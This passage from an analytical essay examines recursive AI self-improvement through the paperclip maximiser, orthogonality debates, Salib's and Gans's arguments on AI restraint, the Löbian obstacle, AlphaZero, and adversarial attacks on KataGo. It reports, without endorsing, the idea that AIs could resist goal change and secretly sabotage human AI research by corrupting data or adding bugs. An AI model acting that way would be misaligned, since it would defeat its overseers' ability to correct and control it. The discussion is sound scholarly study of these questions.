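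Kruel's point about competence is less convincing, because a skilled team could easily correct a missing connection between the machine and its press but overlook a missing energy limit. They would discover the first mistake on the first day, but might not notice the second for years, while the machine is too weak to use more energy than they intended.

### Whether one simple goal can produce curiosity

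Many important discoveries came from research that seemed useless at the time. Kruel gives the example of Benoît Mandelbrot's work on fractals, which film-makers later used to generate landscapes. A society pursues many such lines of research because its members care about different things, including treating rare diseases in kittens. Kruel doubts that a single mind with simple values would have the drives to explore so widely, or that it could come up with revolutionary ideas just because they would be useful.

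In the comments on the post, one reader replied that simple chess and Go programs regularly find fascinating moves, and that an evolutionary search had once designed a circuit that needed parts that weren't connected to the rest. Kruel answered that he had never denied that simple algorithms could be creative, but that it was highly speculative to expect one agent with simple values to match a whole society. The reader also found it hard to believe that an extremely intelligent agent would keep spending too little on research and never notice.

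Suppose an odd research project uses resources that could make 1,000 paperclips and has a 1 in 500 chance of a discovery that yields a million. The project returns 2,000 paperclips on average, so a maximiser should run as many such projects as it can find. It could study kittens for this reason without caring about kittens.

It is hard to know that the chance is about 1 in 500. Kruel calls the most important discoveries "unknown unknowns", and nobody could have worked out in advance what fractals would be worth to film-makers. A machine that knew the history of science could still estimate how often odd projects prove useful, but one that knew only about wire and presses couldn't, and would have no reason to read about fractals to find out. Human curiosity doesn't depend on such estimates, since children explore long before they have any idea what their discoveries might be good for.

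Kruel lists premises that must all be true, including that fast self-improvement is logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible. The more premises he lists, the less likely they seem to all be true. Commenters objected that economic feasibility implies physical possibility, which implies logical possibility, so the three shouldn't count as separate reasons for doubt. One gave the example of someone who never gives a premise a probability above 99%. Two premises together then get at most 98%, but splitting each into three lowers the limit to 94% without any new information. Kruel admitted that he was wrong if he had counted the same doubt twice.

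His objections about goals overlap too. A machine that understood the world well would know that waiting for paperclips to appear by chance is hopeless, could estimate what an upgrade would achieve, and could see the value of speculative research. All the objections are fairly strong unless we assume that the machine has this understanding, which makes most of them much weaker.

### Two meanings of intelligence

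Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a similar complaint about the standard argument that AI might cause human extinction. They reconstruct it from two premises, the orthogonality thesis and what they call the singularity claim, which is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but that "intelligence" means something different in each.

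The singularity claim is about general intelligence like that of humans, but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal without questioning the goal. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, they don't together support the conclusion. Müller and Cannon think this problem remains even if instrumental intelligence is one part of general intelligence, because the thesis would then apply only to that part.

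Müller and Cannon explain the difference between instrumental and general intelligence using frames. A frame is roughly the set of things relevant to a problem. A chess program stays within the frame of the board. An adult playing chess with a young child can step outside it, decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

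Omohundro's chess robot thinks about things beyond chess, such as electricity and money. Müller and Cannon ask why its thinking would stop there. They imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and consider the standard argument's limits on its thinking arbitrary. According to that argument, AlphaGo+++ can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but it apparently can't think that stabbing someone would hurt them, or that some things matter more than winning at Go.

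Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to say that no goal is better than any other, so reflecting on goals would reveal nothing. They reply that the argument's supporters should then state and defend this assumption. The other is to say that the machine might realise its goal was wrong and not be moved to change it. Müller and Cannon leave open whether an agent can have moral insight without any motivation to act on it, but add that this repair would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They don't conclude that AI is safe, since purely instrumental systems could still do great damage, and they allow that they may have missed a sound argument.

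### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that the argument needs only one kind of intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as something separate. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser could reflect on its final goal, and sometimes would. But if it considered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would judge that only by the number of paperclips, so like the chess robot it should nearly always keep its current goal.

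In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximiser would change its own goal. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that threatens to destroy the maximiser, along with every paperclip it comes across, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it does, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of a Swedish mountain. The maximiser agrees and rewrites its goal, because that leads to more paperclips.

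Häggström distinguishes between being able to consider a statement and being able to conclude that it is true. An intelligent agent can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but the more intelligent it is, the less likely it is to believe it. Similarly, AlphaGo+++, the Go machine, can consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means Go wins, the claim is false. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the machine can accept the claim and still not care.

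This is a good answer to the charge that the line is arbitrary, although it depends on the machine having a stable final goal. Häggström concedes that his argument is partly circular here. It would mostly fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He is sceptical that all three hold. He also mentions an intermediate possibility, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to him, in which superintelligent agents that revise their goals end up with one of a limited number of final goals.

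*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes two readings of orthogonality. The weaker is that nearly all combinations of high intelligence and motivation are possible. The stronger is that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any set of motivations. Häggström's maximiser, if it is possible, supports the weaker reading, but it doesn't show how often a general intelligence built by people would keep such a goal.

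Häggström says much less about frames. His machine can consider anything that people can, because the thought experiment starts with a superintelligent machine. He therefore gives a reason to think a broad mind could serve a narrow goal. That doesn't explain how a system with a narrow goal would become broad. This question is the part of Müller and Cannon's argument that matters most for self-improvement.

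Suppose they are right that becoming generally intelligent usually leads a machine to revise its goals. A paperclip maximiser that could foresee this would expect its wiser successor to make fewer paperclips, so it would have a reason not to become generally intelligent.

### Whether intelligence is one ability or many

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (Fodor, 2018) argues that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* uses three meanings of intelligence and needs each for a different claim. The first is the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do, which Bostrom needs to show that a superintelligence would be good at designing AI. The second is a single quantity, a bit like IQ, which he needs to show that the AI's intelligence would grow exponentially. The third is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which he needs to show that the AI could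 keep an absurd goal.

The growth argument is simplest if intelligence is a single quantity, I, that grows in proportion to its current level:

dI/dt = kI

If k is positive and constant, growth is exponential. Fodor objects that if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, there may be no single quantity I to put in the equation. A machine might be excellent at designing chess programs without being good at chess, and getting better at one might not make it better at the other.

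A commenter replied that several abilities could reinforce one another and run away together, just as a single quantity can. Suppose programming (P) and chip design (H) both start at 1, and each improves at a yearly rate of 0.1 times the level of the other:

dP/dt = 0.1H and dH/dt = 0.1P

After 50 years, both have grown about 148-fold, so exponential growth doesn't require a single quantity. If we add chemistry, which also starts at 1 but improves at only 0.001 times the level of programming, it grows only about 2.5-fold in the same period. In the long run it grows at the same percentage rate as programming but stays about a hundred times lower. With no link to programming, it would never improve. Self-improvement can therefore be very fast in some abilities and leave others far behind.

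Fodor accepted that abilities might reinforce one another, but answered that Bostrom hadn't argued for this, and that with dozens of abilities some might hold others back. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied to a similar criticism from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. MIRI said that Bostrom uses a single measure of intelligence only as a toy model, and that his position doesn't assume one exists. MIRI treats it as a separate question whether a machine that keeps getting better at programming would also keep getting better at physics or psychology, or would lag far behind in them. This answers Fodor's complaint about the equation, but evidence is still needed to settle how strongly abilities are linked.

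*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, further supports the idea that a system can have some abilities without others. It endorses the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the assumption that AI advances in a straight line from narrow systems to human-level general intelligence and then superintelligence. Schneider describes "savant" systems, which are superhuman in some applications and far below human level in others.

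Another of Fodor's commenters argued that an AI better than people at every cognitive task would also be better at improving every ability, including the ability to improve, and so could build a successor better than itself. Fodor agreed that such an AI would be better at designing AI, but not that exponential growth would follow. The commenter's argument starts with an AI that is already better than people at every cognitive task, so it doesn't explain how the AI gained such broad abilities.

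### The same goal in two machines

Suppose we give the controller of the stamping press the same utility function as a machine that understands programming, factories and people. The second machine may well plan to redesign itself, while the controller goes on adjusting the press's speed and pressure. Since both have the same goal, the difference comes from what each machine can represent and do.

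The controller might grow into the other machine gradually, but only if someone else, or some training process, supplied the first few additions. It might learn from a camera that worn dies ruin paperclips, and it might learn to order new ones if it had a purchasing account. Both additions would help it make paperclips, but it couldn't have chosen the camera before it could represent what a camera would do for it. Omohundro's argument could begin to apply once the machine knew enough to look for further additions itself. The paperclip maximiser is therefore a reasonable warning about giving an open-ended goal to a machine that already understands the world broadly, but it doesn't explain how a machine would come to have that understanding.

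## A system that cannot trust its improved successor

An AI able to redesign itself may also see a danger in doing so, since the new version might pursue a different goal. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable successor that people have to fear advanced AI. People worry that a very capable system could have almost any goal, that most goals would give it a reason to seize resources, and that nobody knows how to give it the goal they intend (the alignment problem). More ability would still help the AI reach its goal, as it would help Omohundro's chess robot, but only if its successor kept that goal.

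### A rival paperclip maker

Salib imagines a paperclip AI, AI1, that builds a more capable system, AI2, and tells it to collect the world's steel. AI2 starts taking apart the hardware that AI1 runs on. When AI1 tries to stop it, AI2 destroys AI1.

AI1 could instead give AI2 a copy of its own objective, but this doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the objective counts only the paperclips that AI1 makes. AI2's copy will count only the paperclips that AI2 makes, so the two systems will compete for the same wire, and AI2 will be better at competing. Salib expects most objectives to be like this, because a system learns very little from rewards for paperclips that someone else made.

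In a footnote, he accepts that the rivalry disappears if both systems get credit for every paperclip in the universe. The paperclip maximiser in the usual story has such a goal, so it would not object to a replacement that made more paperclips.

Two AIs trained on the same objective can still end up with different goals. Like the maze agent that learns to head for red things instead of doors, AI1 may have learned something slightly different from its training objective. If it got its rewards by bending metal into paperclips, it may have come to value bending. AI2 might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting. AI1 would then see the switch to casting as a disaster, even though AI2 would make more paperclips.

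Salib cites an experiment in which this kind of mistake occurred. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training, there were always more chests than keys. They then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were now useless.

AI1 can copy its training objective because it is readable code. Its learned goal is spread over billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret, so Salib thinks AI1 would face much the same problem as human researchers. A different kind of successor might avoid this problem. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI produced by today's methods might work out how to build a much more comprehensible AI that could understand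 itself.

### Gans's economic model

The economist Joshua Gans had already made a similar argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which presents a formal model of an economy where anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A new paperclip AI starts with no power. It can gain resources by becoming more powerful, and under some conditions it would continue until it had taken everything.

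Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Such an AI would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would use all available resources to become stronger still. The paperclip AI can foresee that it would end up making no paperclips, so it never switches on the power-seeking AI.

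The paperclip AI would still switch on research AIs, such as one that looks for ways to turn wood products into metal. These don't accumulate power, so the paperclip AI can cut off their resources, and they have the same reason as their maker not to switch on a power-seeking AI. The model therefore rules out only self-improvement that involves switching on a power-seeking AI. A paperclip AI could keep getting better at making paperclips while obtaining its materials through voluntary trade.

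Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could build a power-seeking AI whose goal was to hand over what it took. He argues that the second AI could never be sure its job was finished, so it would keep gathering power in case it needed more. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips has the same problem. Gans can't rule out a single, integrated AI that learns to gain power itself and keeps its original goal, in which case the restraint would disappear.

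Salib considers Gans's assumptions contestable and tries to do without them. The second assumption depends on separating research from power, which may be hard in practice, because a research AI that found a cheaper way to cut steel would also have a better way to break into a warehouse.

### Asking for proof

Suppose AI1 will build a successor, AI2, only if it can prove that AI2 is safe. AI1 designs AI2 to act only after proving that an action serves AI1's goal. AI1 can't check all of these proofs in advance, because AI2 is supposed to find actions that AI1 hasn't thought of. So AI1 needs a general guarantee that any action AI2 proves safe really is safe.

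If AI2 uses the same mathematical system as AI1, a guarantee that AI2's proofs are reliable is also a guarantee that AI1's own proofs are reliable. Löb's theorem prevents AI1 from proving this. The theorem applies to any formal system that can express ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. For any statement P, if the system can prove "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove the general guarantee could prove it for the, statement 0 = 1, and so could prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that all its proofs are reliable.

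AI1 may be able to trust a successor that uses a weaker mathematical system. But that successor could trust only one that used an even weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013 and found partial ways around it.

Another approach is to let the successor think but not act. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that this reduces the successor to a theorem-proving assistant, and that for a self-modifying machine it could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) suggests that a system can sometimes prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules for reasoning about knowledge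 and belief so that the obstacle doesn't arise. So the obstacle blocks the most straightforward kind of proof, but it doesn't show that an AI could never have good grounds to trust an equally strong successor.

An AI also doesn't have to insist on proof. People rely on colleagues, computers and their own future selves without proof, and an AI that reasons with probabilities could do the same. Proof is attractive because small risks add up over many upgrades. If each upgrade has a 1% chance of changing the goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 upgrades. If the risk per upgrade is 0.1%, that rises to about 90%.

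### How much risk an upgrade is worth

An AI might accept a considerable risk of losing its goal if the upgrade were good enough. Suppose an upgrade multiplies its output of paperclips by m, but has a probability p of producing a successor that makes none. The upgrade raises the expected number of paperclips if

(1 − p)m > 1, which is the same as p < 1 − 1/m.

An upgrade that doubles output is worth making if the risk of losing the AI's goal is below 50%, and one that increases output tenfold is worth making if the risk is below 90%. If the AI can double its output ten times, with a 30% risk each time, making all ten upgrades raises its expected output about 29-fold, even though its goal has less than a 3% chance of surviving. A pure maximiser of expected paperclips would make all ten, while an AI that cared more about being sure of a decent number would stop much earlier. Salib's argument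 is therefore weaker for the single-minded maximiser of the classic story than for a more cautious system.

However, Salib expects the AI to pause until it has solved alignment, and even a pure maximiser might find that worthwhile. If it expects to operate for 100 years, a year's delay loses about 1% of its output. If it could use that year to cut the risk of the next upgrade from 30% to 1%, it should wait, unless someone is likely to switch it off or overtake it in the meantime.

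These calculations assume that the AI judges the future by its present goal and so, like the chess robot, has a reason to keep it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she won't finish the wall, but by the second day she will no longer want it blue, so she won't be failing to pursue any goal she has.

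A critic replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants the wall to be blue but gives up something she needs to make it blue. This seems right if her goal is for the wall to end up blue. It doesn't apply to an agent that wants to satisfy whatever goal it has at the time. But another critic pointed out that such an agent would have a reason to give itself a very easy goal. An agent that doesn't care whether its goals change would have neither that reason nor Salib's reason to avoid an upgrade.

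### Which ability comes first

Salib argues that an AI's behaviour will depend on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk of doing so, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. An AI that can improve itself will do so if it can't see the risk, but will hold back if it sees the risk and can't align a successor. He assigns a level of danger to each of the six possible orders.

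| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve safely | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
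| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because he expects easier abilities to arrive first. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI might be dangerous, but few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He also argues that an AI needs to understand its own goals before it can deliberately improve itself, and that this understanding is most of what it needs to see the risk.

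Trial and error is a possible exception. A system could try thousands of changes and keep those that raised a test score, without considering what its successor would want. Salib doesn't count this as self-improvement in the relevant sense, since he is answering an argument about rational agents that pursue their goals. Excluding it is fair in a reply to that argument, but the system would still improve.

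Salib also argues that the orders in which alignment comes early are less worrying than they look, because if alignment is easier than improving AI, people should be able to solve it soon too. This assumes that the problem is about equally hard for people and AIs. A commenter on *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* expected it to be substantially easier for an AI, because two minds produced by machine learning will probably resemble each other more than either resembles a human mind. If so, an AI might learn to build successors that share its goal while people still can't build AIs that share human goals.

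### Upgrades that keep the goal

An AI could also look for upgrades that are unlikely to affect its goal, such as more memory, a better search engine, or faster chips to run the same program. It could make small changes and undo any that went wrong. Salib replied on the AI Alignment Forum that a changed AI would want to keep its new goal, so it wouldn't agree to change back. That is a problem if the AI modifies the only running version of itself, but less of one if the original stays in charge, tests a modified copy without giving it any power, and deletes it if the tests go badly.

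Salib accepts that faster hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, but thinks it might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice. He adds that thinking much faster might change a mind's priorities, since the outside world would seem very slow. Making copies would recreate the earlier rivalry if each copy valued only its own work, and a large group of copies might behave in ways that no single copy intended.

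It may also be hard to tell which upgrades are safe. In the interview *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI* (Creighton, 2019), DeepMind safety researcher Ramana Kumar said that reliably preventing even one specific kind of modification might take enough understanding to solve the whole problem of safe self-improvement. But he was talking about people who want a guarantee. An AI willing to take modest risks could start with the upgrades that seemed safest, and some of those would make it better at checking the next ones. Salib's argument seems much stronger against a complete redesign than against such gradual improvement.

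### Holding back while others continue

One cautious AI can't prevent all improvement if others are less cautious. In *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (2025), KvmanThinking asked how an AI could start improving itself before it was clever enough to protect its values. The commenter faul_sname replied that if 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a successor, the remaining one will build it, either because it doesn't care about the successor's goals or because it wrongly expects them to match its own.

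Salib thinks AIs might avoid this by cooperating. They might be able to prove that they intend to hold back by showing one another their code, or to predict what exact copies of themselves will do. The first AIs able to improve themselves might also be few. But people would still be building new AIs, so Salib suggests the existing ones might secretly obstruct human research, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs. They would have a further motive to do this because people tend to stop running old models when better ones arrive.

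An agreement would also have to bind later generations. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a related scheme in which each AI refuses to help build a successor unless the successor comes with the same guarantee. It points out that steering one system's behaviour reliably is already difficult, and that making it last through many generations would presumably be harder.

Salib's paper predicts that progress will plateau when AIs reach roughly the level of an average person, "at least if AIs have their way". In his view, they will understand the danger of building something better but won't yet know how to do it safely. We can compare this prediction with events.

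By December 2026, AI systems were much better than the average person at mathematics and programming, and were still improving. Earlier that year, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem in quantum computing theory. He described it as a preview of mostly automated researchers making new discoveries.

Salib expected that AIs able to see the danger would hold back. He reported that GPT-4 could already explain the risk, including the risk that one AI poses to another. Later models can explain it too, but they help to develop their successors when companies ask them to, which counts against his expectation. They may have no stable goal to protect, or they may simply do the work they are given. In either case, Salib's reason for restraint has not slowed progress so far. This doesn't refute his claim about what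 a goal-directed AI would have reason to do, because people have been making the decisions, and he warned that they might push AI past human level themselves.

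## AlphaZero: superhuman improvement within one kind of game

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that began by playing the board game Go at random. Within three days it was far stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. A more general version called AlphaZero did much the same in chess and in shogi (Japanese chess). Both programs improved by playing against themselves, without learning from human games. They are the nearest real counterpart to Omohundro's chess robot, but each trained version can play only one board game.

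### How the program learns from its own games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that AlphaGo Zero repeats throughout its training:

1. A neural network takes in a board position. It outputs a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
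2. A tree search looks ahead from the position by simulating 1,600 lines of play. It favours moves that the network rates highly, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried. The number of times it tries each move gives a new set of probabilities, π, which are usually much better than the network's own.
3. The program uses the search to choose moves for both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the result, z.
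4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The adjusted network then guides the next round of searches.

Training does this by reducing a single quantity, called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network wrongly predicts who will win, and the second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third is a small penalty on the size of the network's adjustable numbers, θ, which makes it less likely to memorise particular games.

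Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search finds that the move captures a large group of stones and uses 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The training target for that move is then 75%, so training raises its probability. When a similar position comes up, the network will suggest the move immediately, and the search can look further ahead. This is recursive self-improvement in a limited sense, because a better network improves the search and a better search gives the network better targets, but the training procedure stays the same.

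The criterion for improvement was also fixed. After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's latest network played 400 games against the best network so far, and replaced it if the new one won more than 55%. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually, but game results still determined what it learned, and it couldn't change the rules that decided those results.

The best network played 25,000 games in each round, and the three-day run produced 4.9 million games. That makes about 196 rounds, averaging roughly 22 minutes each.

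### Match results and the speed of training

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero on three games and played it against a leading program in each.

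| Game | Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The training times are short partly because 5,000 specialised chips played the games in parallel. One chip would have needed about five years to play the chess games. A person who played one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years. No step in the training loop requires waiting for anything in the outside world, so computing power is the main limit on its pace.

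Chess also limits how far AlphaZero can improve. Experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If AlphaZero played perfectly, every game against itself would be a draw, and it would have nothing more to learn from the results. Its improvement at chess therefore isn't open-ended by the usual definition, although it can far surpass human play before it stops.

### Why AlphaZero stayed narrow

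*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a book on games and reinforcement learning, describes AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong, which is true of its learning method. But Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network that beat Stockfish cannot represent a move in Go. Its output covers 4,672 possible chess moves, while the Go network's output covers the 361 points of the board and the option to pass.

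For each new game, people have to supply the rules, a way to represent the board and a list of possible moves. The rules serve as a perfect simulator, so AlphaZero can compute exactly what position a move will lead to. It never has to run an experiment, interpret a blurry picture or infer what another person knows.

Knowledge of anything outside the game wouldn't improve AlphaZero's score. Suppose a chess network somehow learned that human players get tired late in the evening. Its opponent in training is always itself, so this knowledge wouldn't help it predict a result or choose a move, and nothing in training would reinforce it.

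AlphaZero supports the claim that one goal brings many abilities, but only within a game. AlphaGo Zero worked out openings, endgames and the standard sequences that professionals play in the corners, and later came to favor corner sequences that were previously unknown. It learned "ladders", long chains of captures that human beginners learn early, surprisingly late.

### Who makes the improvements

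AlphaZero's search compares moves, and separate training code written by people changes the network. No move in chess or Go stands for "train for another day" or "try a different kind of network", so AlphaZero can't look for upgrades, as Omohundro's robot does, or refuse them.

People did redesign it, with large effects. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 points to AlphaGo's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. Combining two networks into one added around another 600. A player with a 600-point advantage should win about 97% of games. The imagined robot would have a reason to look for upgrades like these, but here the researchers had the reasons and the ideas.

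AlphaZero therefore shows that a system can improve enormously without having improvement as a goal. It can't tell us whether a system that understood its own design would try to change it. (Some programs do edit their own code, but AlphaZero isn't one of them.)

### How KataGo's skill fails

Self-play can also leave surprising gaps in a program's skill at its own game. The best evidence comes from KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

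The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training this attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, but it worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a new attacker, which let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo detected the danger too late to save it.

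This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It still won 72% when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move. Yet it played ordinary Go so badly that it lost to amateurs. Human experts learned to use the trick without a computer's help, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other strong Go programs that are vulnerable to it.

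An idealised form of self-play ends with a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo played millions of games against an opponent with the same habits and blind spots. If neither side ever tries to capture a ring, misjudging rings doesn't lose any games, so the improvement criterion can't detect the weakness.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. One came from KataGo's developer, who had started some of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings in them. This stopped the original attacker, but a retrained one won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports that the attacker won 27% at 65,536 simulations, so the defence worked to some extent. The developer then added more positions, but another attacker won 56% of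 games at 65,536 simulations.

Next, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The final defender could beat the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move. The researchers also tried a different type of neural network, which was vulnerable too. They suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability.

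An opponent who plays normally has a much harder time. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 after starting each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Shin was not confident he could win consistently with two, and Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

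KataGo is therefore better than the best human at ordinary Go but vulnerable to a trick that amateurs can easily learn to stop. A rating measures how well a program does against the opponents it has played, and can be a poor guide to how it will do against a very different one. If this can happen within a game with fixed rules, a high score in one domain is weak evidence of ability in another.

### The case that reward is enough

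David Silver, who led the work on both programs, is more optimistic about what a single goal can produce. In *Reward is enough*, he and his colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's approach could produce general intelligence if the environment were as complex as the natural world instead of as simple as Go.

"Reward Is Enough" describes an agent that gets a reward of +1 whenever it collects a round pebble. The agent would need to recognise pebbles, handle them and find its way to beaches. It could collect more by understanding the tides, using vehicles and persuading people to help. Eventually it might invent new technology or build a pebble-collecting corporation. The goal is as trivial as making paperclips, but an almost unlimited range of knowledge could help the agent pursue it.

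The argument's hypothesis is that we can understand all the abilities that make up intelligence as ways to get reward. Its conjecture is that a powerful enough learner in a rich environment would acquire them. If an agent keeps adjusting its behaviour to get more reward, it should end up with any ability it repeatedly needs in its environment. An animal, for example, has to forage, fight and flee, and faces new versions of each problem throughout its life.

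The agent has to come across a useful behaviour before it can learn that the behaviour is useful. Suppose that setting up the pebble corporation takes 20 correct decisions in a row, each with 10 options, and brings in no extra pebbles until the end. An agent that chose at random would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it would probably become very good at collecting pebbles along the beach instead.

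Go largely avoids this problem because it has two advantages that a beach lacks. Every game has a winner, even between two players who move at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. Its opponent also improved at the same rate as it did, which kept the games at a suitable level.

Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can learn from more than its reward. It can predict what it will see next, set itself subgoals and watch others. But they offer no guarantee about how much experience it would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. Their thesis gives good reason to think that the best pebble collector would be generally intelligent, but much less reason to think that training an agent to collect pebbles would produce that collector.

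### Replies and the authors' later position

In his reply, *Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021), Herbert Roitblat argues that the thesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that it rests on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. The criticism is fair against the hypothesis, because almost any behaviour maximises some reward, and if an agent fails to become intelligent, a defender can always say that its environment wasn't rich enough. The conjecture is easier to test, because researchers can make environments richer and see whether the agents trained in them become more broadly capable.

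Another objection is to using a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues argue that one reward can represent a weighted combination of several aims, and that methods with several separate rewards are for special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this, and Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) apply the objection to building AI with the right goals in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. Suppose a delivery robot gets 1 point for each minute it saves and loses 100 for each person it injures. It will accept an injury to save 101 minutes, which its designers may never have intended. This is a good reason to worry about what a reward-maximising system would do, but it has less bearing on how capable the system would become, since a robot with a badly chosen reward may still need to learn a great deal.

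By 2025, AI systems had become much broader in a different way, by learning from huge amounts of human writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) accept that language models have achieved "a sweeping level of generality" this way, but predict that the next agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience. That September, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a machine what people already know doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself (Physics World, 2025).

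There is some support for this in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof as reliably as the rules of Go decide a winner. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes AlphaProof, which learned from attempting proofs that were checked this way. In 2024 it was the core of a system that achieved a silver-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* also points to reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which learned complex reasoning from a simple reward. But DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that had already gained broad ability from text before it received any reward. Its success shows that reward can improve a system with broad ability, but not whether reward could have produced that ability in the first place.

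### New discoveries in a narrow world

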